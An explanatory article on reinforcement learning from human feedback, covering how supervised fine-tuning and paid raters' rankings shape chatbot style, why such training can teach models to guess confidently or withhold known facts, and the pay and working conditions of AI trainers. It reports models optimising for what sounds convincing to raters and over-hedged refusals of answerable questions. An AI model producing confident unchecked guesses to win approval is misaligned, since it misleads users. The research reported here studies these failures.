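# Reinforcement learning from human feedback with paid trainers: how it shapes a chatbot's style and what it does to accuracy

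## How paid trainers turn a text predictor into a chat assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. People compare replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer then trains the language model to write replies that the second model scores highly. The best-known product of this method is ChatGPT, the chat assistant that OpenAI released in November 2022. Most of the people who compare replies are paid contractors. Research papers call them labelers, raters or annotators, and OpenAI (2022) called them AI trainers when it announced ChatGPT. Their judgements influence both the style of a chatbot's replies (their length, tone and how confident the wording is) and how often the replies are wrong. Improving one does not necessarily improve the other.

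### Continuing text and answering questions

A chat assistant starts as a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. During pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of web pages and books and adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. To generate text, the model picks a probable token, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text.

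That procedure doesn't specifically train the model to answer questions. On the web, an answer often follows a question, but in an exam paper or a list of essay topics, another question may follow. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, illustrated this to reporters with a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. According to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*, GPT-3, then OpenAI's base model, might well respond with more requests of the same form, about climate change or the big bang. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), it moves on to theories of gravity and relativity instead. Leike explained that GPT-3 was "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

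*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows replies from GPT-3 beside replies from InstructGPT, the version trained on human feedback. When a prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments in French. When asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options without choosing one.

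These cases make the base model look less able than it is. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate the behaviour, and they note that GPT-3 answers the question about the code roughly half the time. A user can also get a base model to answer by typing a few worked examples before the request, which makes an answer the likely continuation. When trainers compared outputs directly, they preferred InstructGPT's to GPT-3's 85 ± 3% of the time, but only 71 ± 4% of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples. Some of what human feedback adds is therefore a tendency to answer by default, which a patient user could also get by adding examples to the prompt.

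OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the process as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The amounts of computation fit that description. Ouyang and colleagues put pretraining at 3,640 petaflop/s-days and the training of the largest InstructGPT model at 60. A petaflop/s-day is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a million billion operations a second. OpenAI estimates that such a small stage has a limited capacity to teach the model anything new. It can much more easily change how the model uses what it learned in pretraining.

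### The recipe, on one request

Suppose that a user types Leike's request: explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. OpenAI prepared ChatGPT for such a message in three steps.

Trainers began by writing demonstrations, which are replies or whole conversations for the model to imitate. For ChatGPT, they wrote both the user's messages and the assistant's replies. OpenAI gave them model-written suggestions to help with the replies, so some of the text in these "human" demonstrations may have come from a model. OpenAI did not report in its announcement how much of the suggested text trainers kept. It mixed these conversations with the older InstructGPT demonstrations, which it converted to dialogue.

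The developer then trains the base model on the demonstrations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model is still trained to predict the next token, but every document it now sees is a request followed by a helpful reply. A reply therefore becomes the probable continuation of a request, and the model that once continued a list of essay topics now writes about astronauts. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT did not say how many demonstrations it collected. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to do this work, and the SFT set covered about 13,000 prompts.

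Next, OpenAI took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked a model-written message at random, had the model generate several alternatives to it, and asked trainers to rank the alternatives by quality. For the moon request, there might be four. One says in three short sentences that people flew to the Moon, took pictures and came home, and another tells the same story at three times the length. A third is lively and warm but puts the landing in 1968, a year too early. The last explains orbital mechanics. A trainer might rank the long version first, the short one second, the lively one third and the orbital mechanics last.

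Each judgement that one reply is better than another to the same message is a comparison, so a ranking of four replies contains six comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed their trainers between four and nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36. OpenAI used the comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a message and a reply and returns one number. The gap between two replies' numbers represents the odds that a trainer would prefer one to the other. The reward model receives only the order of the replies, so it can't distinguish a trainer who ranked a lively reply below two others because its date was wrong from one who missed the error and simply liked the other two better.

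The last step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced by SFT. No person reads the replies during this stage. For InstructGPT, it used about 31,000 prompts from customers and no human labels. OpenAI ran the process several times for ChatGPT.

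In SFT, the model learns style by imitating sentences that a trainer wrote or approved, but reinforcement learning can lead the model to settle on wording that no trainer wrote, as long as the reward model scores that wording well.

Before the method was applied to chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train software on tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot easily demonstrate, such as moving a robot with many joints. Having a person score every attempt would have cost too much, so they trained a network to predict people's choices and used its predictions as scores. Contractors compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, spending three to five seconds on each pair. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the software's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of feedback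 was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to language by training models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger trained by imitation alone. InstructGPT then extended the method from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers typed, and ChatGPT applied it to conversation.

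Post-training, which is everything a developer does to a base model after pretraining, has since grown to include a broad set of techniques, which Lambert (2025) surveys in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists among them both feedback from AI models instead of people and rewards from tasks, such as mathematics and code, whose answers a program can check. Developers also extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks by having an AI judge score replies against a written list of criteria, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes.

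### Fluency, accuracy and confidence

When a trainer ranks one reply above another, that single ranking reflects at least three properties: fluency (how well the text reads), accuracy (whether what it states is true), and confidence (how sure it sounds, or how much probability the model assigns to it). Studies of human feedback often disagree because they measure different properties.

People can score these properties separately if asked. Stiennon and colleagues had trainers rate summaries on a seven-point scale for coherence (how easy the summary is to read on its own), accuracy, coverage of the important points and overall quality. Accuracy meant agreement with the original post, which the trainer had in view. Checking a claim about the world is harder. The meaning of "hallucination" varies in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues counted a hallucination when a model made up information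 in a task, such as summarising, where everything should have come from the supplied text. Many other authors use the word for any false statement that a model presents as fact.

Assertiveness is how confident an answer's wording sounds. "The landing was in 1968" is more assertive than "I believe it was around 1968", but equally wrong. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model gives 70% confidence to each of a hundred answers and seventy are correct, it is perfectly calibrated, even though thirty answers are false. There is some theoretical reason to expect a base model to be calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) derives calibration from the objective that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) share. It offers no reason to expect calibration after RLHF, but allows that a model might keep it.

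A few published replies show that an answer can have some of these properties without the others. Asked about the time Christopher Columbus came to the US in 2015, InstructGPT answered fluently and assertively, but falsely, that he had come and was very excited to be there. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed the relevant factors, and only then mentioned that the pumpkin might break. That reply contains little that is false, but it is much too unsure. GPT-3 answered the same question by claiming that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged partly because their instructions told trainers to reward epistemic humility, which led the reward model to favor hedged answers in general. OpenAI selected all of these prompts, so they don't show how common such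 replies were.

### OpenAI's three reasons for plausible errors

In its announcement of ChatGPT, OpenAI warned that the model sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and gave three reasons this was hard to fix. It also credited RLHF with substantially reducing untruthful outputs. OpenAI gave no measurements for either statement in the announcement, so both are best taken as claims from a developer that knew the system well and had a product to launch.

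OpenAI's first point was that reinforcement learning had no source of truth. The reward model predicts human approval, and no step in the training loop checks facts. In a talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said that human approval comes down to "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that a trainer may lack the information to verify a given statement. A ranking also records only that one answer is better, not how much better or how much more correct it is. If this is right, training should reduce the errors that trainers catch but leave those they tend to miss.

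OpenAI reported that training a model to be more cautious, the obvious remedy, made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. It is unclear how strict this trade-off is. Schulman also said that models seem able to estimate whether they have the answer, at least on simple questions. A model that used these estimates could decline more selectively and turn away fewer questions it could answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) identifies a different obstacle in how developers test their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns an average of 0.3 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance, so a developer who trains it not to guess will lower its scores.

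The remaining reason is that the ideal answer, OpenAI wrote, depends on what the model knows, while a trainer's demonstration reflects what the trainer knows. (Here, the model "knows" information if training has left it recoverable from the model.) Schulman's example was a question asking for the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, with the answer "Solo". This demonstration teaches the model to report a fact it has if the film appeared in the pretraining text, but otherwise teaches it to produce something that looks like a film title, even though the demonstrated answer is correct. The trainer can't tell which of these the model is learning.

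The essay *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* argues more generally that a model imitating a better-informed person will ask for information only as often as that person did, fill the gaps with guesses, and act on those guesses as confidently as if it knew the facts. If the person knew less than the model, the model will hold back things it could have said. This may not contradict the theoretical case for calibration after SFT. A model that doesn't know the name of the third Apollo 11 astronaut could, over many attempts, guess several names in the right proportions and still state each one as confidently as the trainer stated the correct name.

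According to the essay, reinforcement learning could in principle fix this, because a consistently overconfident or underconfident model earns less reward than a calibrated one. That holds only if the reward depends on being correct. If it depends on what a trainer found convincing, a confident guess that nobody checks earns as much reward as a fact.

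## Written conversations: how the model learns a voice and a habit of answering

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same calculation as pretraining, but on a far smaller and more uniform set of texts. That uniformity largely explains why the model gains a recognisable voice but few new facts. It also learns a habit of answering whether or not it has the answer.

### The loss on each word

For each demonstration, the model receives the user's message and then the trainer's reply, one token at a time. Before each token of the reply, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The training program looks up the probability of the token that the trainer actually wrote and takes its negative logarithm. The average over the whole reply is the loss, the number that training reduces:

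L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the user's message, T is the number of tokens in the reply and yₜ is the token at position t. The program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower L and moves on to the next demonstration. One pass through all the demonstrations is called an epoch.

In an example with invented probabilities, a trainer's reply about the moon landing opens with "Sure" and later gives the date "1969". The base model gives "Sure" a probability of only 0.01, because few web pages continue that way, and "1969" a probability of 0.9. The losses at these tokens are 4.6 and 0.1 respectively. Training raises a token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, which is 0.99 for "Sure" and 0.1 for "1969", so it changes the opening much more than the date.

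Training adjusts the model as strongly toward a fact it lacks as toward the word "Sure", but the style is repeated across demonstrations and the fact often isn't. Hundreds of demonstrations share a friendly opening, short paragraphs and a prompt finish, so the adjustments add up and the model learns to answer any message that way. The name of the county where a particular village lies may appear in only one demonstration, and learning it doesn't help the model place the next village.

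The model also learns turn-taking from a repeated pattern. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) put a special token at the end of every turn. The model learns to predict that token like any other, so it learns where to stop instead of writing the user's next message.

### A thousand examples

To see how few demonstrations would be enough, Zhou and colleagues trained LLaMa, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on exactly 1,000. Three quarters came from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. They varied the subjects but kept the replies in one style. Crowd workers then compared the answers of the resulting model, LIMA, with those of commercial chatbots on 300 test prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 65% of the time against OpenAI's DaVinci003, a model trained with human feedback, and 43% of the time against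 GPT-4.

The researchers took this as evidence for what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. Their most striking evidence came from ten live conversations, in which LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns. None of its 1,000 training examples had more than one exchange. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46 turns. The test was small and the researchers graded it themselves, but 30 dialogues could hardly have taught a model to converse from nothing.

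More data of the same kind didn't help. Training a smaller LLaMa model on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples left the quality of its answers about the same, as graded by ChatGPT.

Zhou and colleagues measured preference, not factual accuracy. In one of their published conversations, LIMA mentions Neil Armstrong's first step on the Moon, then a few messages later writes a fictional essay in which Buzz Aldrin steps out before Armstrong, though the user hadn't asked to change the order.

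### Copying ChatGPT's manner

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, did measure both. Their demonstrations came from ChatGPT instead of trainers. They collected conversations that users had posted online and trained LLaMA models of 7 and 13 billion parameters to reproduce ChatGPT's side. Crowd workers compared the best imitation model with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal or better.

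The style had transferred almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. This was close to the limit, since ChatGPT itself used a list again only 83% of the time when given the same prompt twice. GPT-4 judged the tone authoritative in 57% of the base model's answers and in 98% or 99% of the imitations' answers, even with the least training data.

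Factual accuracy, however, fell. On Natural Questions, a test of knowledge about subjects covered in Wikipedia, the 7-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 17% to 10% and the larger model's from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which required an exact match and so could penalise a correct answer given in a chatty sentence. The researchers suspect that conversational training conflicts with the format of such tests. Even so, the models' tone improved without a matching gain in knowledge, and the crowd workers mostly did not notice.

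Demonstrations can, however, improve factual performance if they resemble the test. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the models on 6,000 short factual questions with ChatGPT's answers, the models' scores rose to 22% and 27%. The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from new facts and how much from better use of facts the models already had.

### Newer tests of the superficial view

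Both studies used early LLaMa models, and the superficial alignment hypothesis was vague enough that critics and supporters could read the same results differently. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) made the hypothesis measurable by defining the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length in bits of the shortest program that brings the model to a chosen score. The program might contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small set of extra parameters. If a short program is enough, most of the needed information was already in the model.

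Olmo3 32B, an open model, scored below 30% on school mathematics before any adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes or the size of a short paragraph, raised the score to 72.2%. The last few points can require a far larger program. SmolLM3, a smaller model, needed around 6 gigabytes to reach its best mathematics score, unless the researchers started from the version its developers had already post-trained. This is consistent with the objection, raised by Lambert among others, that performance keeps improving with far more than a thousand examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with post-trained models is weakened because the developers had included training data for these tests in post-training.

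Their tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about facts. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that a small set of stylistic tokens accounts for much of the difference between base and chat models, but argues that reasoning ability may not be so superficial. For facts, the newer evidence still favours the 2023 view. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), models fine-tuned on a specialist subject correctly answered up to 80% of questions that resembled the training data, but none about newly introduced entities with uncommon names.

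### Schulman's argument, with 100 questions

If SFT adds few facts, a demonstration that contains a fact the model lacks poses a problem. Schulman illustrated this problem with the title of the Han Solo film. In the same 2023 talk, according to The Decoder, he described the base model as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it a small function that works on the graph and produces words. The function can learn to look up facts in the graph, but it can't find a fact that isn't there.

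Suppose a trainer writes replies to 100 factual questions. The model can answer 60 of them correctly. The trainer knows the answers to 70, including 45 of the model's 60. She answers those 70 and writes "I don't know" for the other 30.

| Who knows the answer | Questions | What the trainer writes | What the model learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45 | The answer | State a fact it has |
| Only the trainer | 25 | The answer | Make up something that looks like an answer |
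| Only the model | 15 | "I don't know" | Hold back a fact it has |
| Neither | 15 | "I don't know" | Admit that it lacks the fact |

Everything the trainer wrote is honest and all her answers are correct, but 25 of her 70 answers train the model to guess, and half of her admissions of ignorance train it to withhold information.

Now assume, generously, that the model can tell perfectly which answers it knows. Among its 60 known questions it saw 45 answers, or 75%. Among its 40 unknown ones it saw 25, or about 63%. A model that reproduces those frequencies answers nearly as often when it is ignorant as when it is informed, since the trainer's "I don't know" marks the limits of her knowledge and only loosely those of the model's. (It may also learn which subjects trainers tend to know about, which would be a different skill.)

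A better-informed trainer makes this worse. If she looks up the 30 answers she lacks, the model no longer learns to withhold anything, but the number of demonstrations that teach it to guess rises from 25 to 40. Schulman expected small models trained on ChatGPT's output to learn to guess too, because ChatGPT can supply many answers that they lack.

### Training on facts the model didn't have

The argument was a conjecture in 2023. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested part of it on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, using short questions about places, people and works from the Wikidata database.

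The researchers first tested which questions the model could already answer. For each question they wrote ten different prompts, each with four random worked examples, and collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones per prompt. If none of these 170 answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. For example, when asked where Benedict is located, the model answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct Hubbard County. They divided the known facts into three grades by how reliably the model answered correctly. About 36% of the questions were classed as unknown, and after fine-tuning the models still answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly, which suggests that the sorting worked.

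The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, fine-tuned the model on each, and tested it on questions that weren't in the training data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned few of them and they did almost no harm. With 50 epochs it learned them all, and accuracy on the test questions fell. Across all the runs, a straight line described the relationship well:

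test accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

On this estimate, learning the unknown half of a training set lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. Measured accuracy for the half-and-half set fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. The source of the errors is clearer in the extreme case, where every training example was unknown. The model lost access to facts it used to produce reliably. Its accuracy on questions the base model had always answered correctly dropped from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

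The choice of known facts also mattered. Training only on the best-known ones gave 40.5% accuracy overall, while training on facts the model sometimes got wrong gave 43.6%. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches format and also affects how well a model uses what it already knows. They tested only one model, on short answers, and call for tests on longer text.

### Guessing or forgetting

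In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later repeated the design with other models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In their main runs, accuracy on questions about known facts that weren't in the training data rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, while the model picked up the question-and-answer format. Accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. It didn't fall when the training set contained no unknown facts.

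Updating only the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, separated the two kinds of learning. The model learned the format but just 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on the held-out questions stayed at 93%. This is some of the most direct evidence that SFT can change how a model answers without changing its factual knowledge.

The effect was milder with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions and replies. Held-out factual accuracy ended 7.4 points below the peak across the runs but only 2.6 points below where that model had started, and GPT-style preference scores improved. What trainers write for a chatbot is more like Alpaca than like lists of obscure counties, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide to ordinary practice.

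Kaplan and colleagues then asked whether Schulman's explanation accounts for the lost accuracy. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes. If the model were only learning to answer without knowledge, both kinds of name should reduce accuracy equally. With a million invented facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while the codes lowered it by no more than 4. With 10,000 facts, names that were part word and part code caused a drop between those of the other two kinds. The researchers conclude that new facts mainly overwrite or disturb old facts about similar-looking names. For example, after learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model may put Milan there too.

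That is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't refute much of Schulman's argument. All the test questions concerned facts the model had known, whereas he was explaining why a model answers when it doesn't know. The model might also have learned to guess only about places with code-like names, which would be a different explanation for why its answers about Milan didn't suffer. There is also separate evidence of imitation. In a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, cited by Gekhman and colleagues, fine-tuned models answered unfamiliar questions with replies like those attached to the unknown examples in their training data. Forgetting and imitation could easily occur in the same model.

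### Writing "I don't know" in the right places

Schulman's argument does not imply that SFT must teach a model to guess. If models imitate the replies given to unknown examples, those replies could also be admissions of ignorance. In the example of 100 questions, a trainer who answered the 60 the model knew and wrote "I don't know" for the other 40 would be teaching it to abstain.

Gekhman and colleagues tried this with their half-and-half training set, replacing the answer to every unknown question with "I don't know". The retrained model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that is about 36 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 refusals. Ordinary training produced 43 correct and 57 wrong, so the change prevented about 35 errors but lost about seven correct answers. Extra training no longer reduced the model's accuracy on the questions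 it answered.

Schulman had proposed including expressions of uncertainty in demonstrations, but thought they would teach the model only how to express doubt, and that it would need reinforcement learning to learn when to do so. In the experiment, however, the matched examples did teach the model something about when to refuse, at least for one-line answers. If it had refused at random, its accuracy on the remaining questions would have stayed near 43%.

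Matching examples to what a model has already learned is harder with real conversations. A long reply may contain a dozen claims, only some of which the model has learned, and a developer would have to test each one on that particular model, then repeat the work for the next model. Meta's developers partly did this for Llama 3, according to Gekhman and colleagues, by aligning its instruction examples with what the model had learned in pretraining. Later training can also undo what the examples teach. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that post-training, like most benchmarks, treats "I don't know" no better than a wrong answer.

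## Rankings: what trainers are told to reward and what they reward in practice

Trainers' rankings determine which of a model's habits remain after reinforcement learning. If trainers rank "I don't know" below a confident guess, a model that learned to admit ignorance during supervised fine-tuning will learn to guess again.

Trainers who ranked replies for InstructGPT saw a customer's request with one model reply at a time. They scored each reply from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, and then ranked all the replies from best to worst. According to Ouyang and colleagues, one of the questions asked whether the reply contained a hallucination. But the reward model was trained only on the rankings, so an invented detail could lower a reply's reward only if it led the trainer to rank that reply lower.

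### InstructGPT's trainers and their instructions

OpenAI screened candidate trainers with four tests. Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, ranked several replies by overall quality, wrote demonstrations for sensitive requests, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its own researchers on the first two tests and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the third. None of the tests specifically measured whether a candidate could find a false statement, though the ranking test may have favoured people who could.

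After onboarding, the trainers worked from written instructions and could ask researchers questions in a shared chat room. OpenAI acknowledged that the model learned the researchers' preferences as well as the trainers', because researchers also gave feedback on particular examples and talked with trainers informally. Nineteen trainers answered an anonymous survey. Three quarters of them were under 35, and most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Overall, they enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though some found it repetitive.

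Ouyang and colleagues published part of the instructions for their final evaluations, which asked trainers to look for replies that were helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful reply used clear language, answered the question the user meant to ask, and didn't ramble. A truthful reply was accurate and didn't mislead. For example, if a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the reply had to correct the false premise, and saying that the matter was unclear would fail. A harmless reply avoided abusive language and bad real-world advice, among other things.

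For most tasks, OpenAI told trainers to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. It made an exception when one reply was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, as long as the subject wasn't high-stakes, such as medicine or law. For example, a trainer judging explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old could reasonably have preferred a lively one that got the year wrong by one over a correct one that the child couldn't follow.

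These were the rules for testing the finished model. While trainers were producing the data for the reward model, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above both truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues explain that a different order would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request, which they left to future work. The order may have mattered little for ordinary factual questions, since a false answer doesn't help the user. It could have mattered more when trainers had to choose between an honest "I don't know" and a reply that attempted the task.

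The mix of requests probably mattered too. Among the customer prompts behind the comparisons, 45.6% were requests to generate text such as a story, and 11.2% were requests for ideas. Only 12.4% were open questions that tested the model's knowledge, and 2.6% were questions about a supplied text. So trainers were mostly judging writing, often with no single correct answer to check it against.

### How often trainers agreed

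InstructGPT's trainers agreed with each other on 72.6 ± 1.5% of comparisons. A simple model gives a sense of what that means. Suppose each trainer, working alone, picks the more popular of two replies with probability p. Two trainers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84. On this assumption, roughly one judgement in six goes against the more popular choice. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so trainers were presumably near-unanimous on some and close to guessing on others.

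A second group of trainers, whom OpenAI hired from the same suppliers but didn't screen, agreed with each other slightly more often, 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Screening therefore doesn't seem to have been necessary for this level of agreement. Researchers in the earlier summarisation project by Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other 73 ± 4% of the time, so paid trainers aren't the only people who disagree this often.

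Agreement was lower in an earlier project. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers gave Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons, but agreed with its labelers on only 38% of judgements about sentiment and 46% about summaries. These percentages can't be compared directly with InstructGPT's, because some of the project's comparisons were among four samples. Two people choosing at random among four samples would agree a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for two.

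Agreement between trainers also doesn't show that their judgements were correct. Two trainers who both miss a wrong date will agree about the reply that contains it. The 2019 researchers warned that if the same people supply both the training data and the final evaluation, a model can score well by exploiting quirks in how those people label text.

### Rating work in 2025 and 2026

Scale AI, which supplied some of InstructGPT's trainers, launched the platform Outlier in 2023, where remote freelancers write prompts and grade model replies for an hourly rate. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes how one of them, California journalist Eliza Partika, works. She mostly works in 30-minute blocks, reading real, anonymised conversations from products such as Meta AI or ChatGPT and rating the model's replies with a rubric, a written list of criteria.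 For a cover letter, she checks that it uses the experience named in the job description, is grammatical and has the right tone. She looks up the answers to science and mathematics questions.

*I spent 18 months training generative AI* (The Spinoff, 2025) describes an anonymous editor's work for a large data company, which ended in September 2025. She rated replies for accuracy, instruction following, writing style and safety. By her account, instructions changed constantly and without warning, and every task was timed. She had up to three hours for a long task that involved finding an image, inventing several questions about it and writing the ideal replies. If the timer ran out before she submitted, she could lose hours of work without pay. Her supervisor once told her that her quality was high but that the company was unhappy with her speed, since it didn't want her to use all the time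 it allowed. She never learned how the company measured speed.

Style work can be quite detailed. Khaleda Khan, who trained the chatbot Grok for xAI, said in the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* that the job was like "being an editor of a robot". She marked unnatural phrasing and problems of tone, but a large part of her work was tracing how Grok had reached an answer and correcting it when it made up facts about politics, crime or the news. Everyone Nieman Lab interviewed at Outlier also described a lot of fact-checking. Many compared it to spot-checking the figures, names and other definite statements in an article.

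So trainers do more than react to style. How thoroughly they check claims is harder to establish, and their pay gives reasons for doubt. The Spinoff's writer started at US$40 an hour. Her rate fell in steps to $25 for a set number of minutes per task, then about $14 for any further time until the task expired. A trainer who used that further time to verify a claim earned a little over half her normal rate. On many projects, the writer reports, people had to accept the lower rate, prepare without pay or submit poor work.

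Trainers' hourly pay varies widely. Contractors who checked answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, could make as little as $14 an hour and worked to frantic deadlines with minimal training, according to Fortune (2023). Partika's Outlier projects mostly paid $17 to $20, while another journalist on the platform earned about $35. Outlier workers in five countries told AlgorithmWatch, for *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, that the company mostly didn't pay for training and meetings. A language specialist in Portugal estimated that she earned less than the minimum wage when those hours were included.

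The sociologist Antonio Casilli told AFP in October 2025 that most of this work also lacks the protections of employment. The month before, almost 250 people lost their jobs at GlobalLogic, a subcontractor that helps train Google's chatbot Gemini, after several of them complained about differences in pay. These reports come from workers who chose to speak to journalists or campaigners, so they can't establish what is typical across tens of thousands of people.

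Developers have moved part of the work to specialists. *You Could Be Next*, a feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, reports on laid-off lawyers, scientists and history PhDs who now train AI. An extract in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* opens with a former content marketer answering an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up. Mercor, which recruits such people, offers from $10 an hour for bilingual work to $150 for finance experts, according to Fortune (2026). Its contractors use a detailed rubric to grade a model's attempt at a task such as a legal brief or a financial memo. Mercor says that its average rate is $86 an hour and that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025.

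Google's guidelines had told GlobalLogic's raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Google removed this option, at least for a time, according to internal guidance that TechCrunch saw in December 2024 and Engadget described in *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. A doctor, for example, could no longer skip a question about law. She could judge whether the reply was clear and polite, but she would have had to research the law to know whether it was right.

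### The cost of checking a fact

A trainer can judge a reply's tone just by reading it. When she reads the reply about the moon landing, she can tell whether it's friendly, clear and suitable for a six-year-old. But to notice that its date is wrong, she has to know the correct date already or look it up, and she won't look it up unless she suspects an error or checks every claim. Checking a reply with twelve factual statements may take twelve searches, and a search that confirms a statement usually doesn't change the ranking.

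If a company pays by the task, each search to check a fact also reduces what a trainer earns per hour. Bisma Farooq, a journalist in India who labelled data for Invisible Technologies, told the Reuters Institute that her income depended on how many tasks she completed. Reviews give trainers a reason to search anyway. At The Spinoff writer's company, reviewers checked every task before it went to the client, and bad scores could get a trainer removed from a project. But a reviewer has to do the same search to detect a factual error the trainer missed.

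Pay rates in one experiment give a rough idea of how long workers spent on each task. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) paid crowdworkers 30 pence to give overall quality scores to a pair of replies and 60 pence to check a pair for errors. Median earnings were just over £13 an hour for both tasks, which implies about 83 seconds for scoring and 166 for error checking. In less than three minutes, a typical worker on the error task therefore read a request, which might include an entire news article, read two replies, and checked both for a long list of faults. The instructions asked workers to use Wikipedia or Google to check facts, but most can't have looked up very much.

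### Separating quality from errors

Hosking and colleagues wanted to know which faults an overall score reflects. They collected 900 texts, some written by four chat models and others by people for comparison. Each text summarised a news article, described a product or explained how to do something. One group of crowdworkers rated each text's quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. Keeping the groups separate mattered because people who have just searched a text for errors may then score it differently.

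The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score:

predicted score = baseline − Σ wₖeₖ

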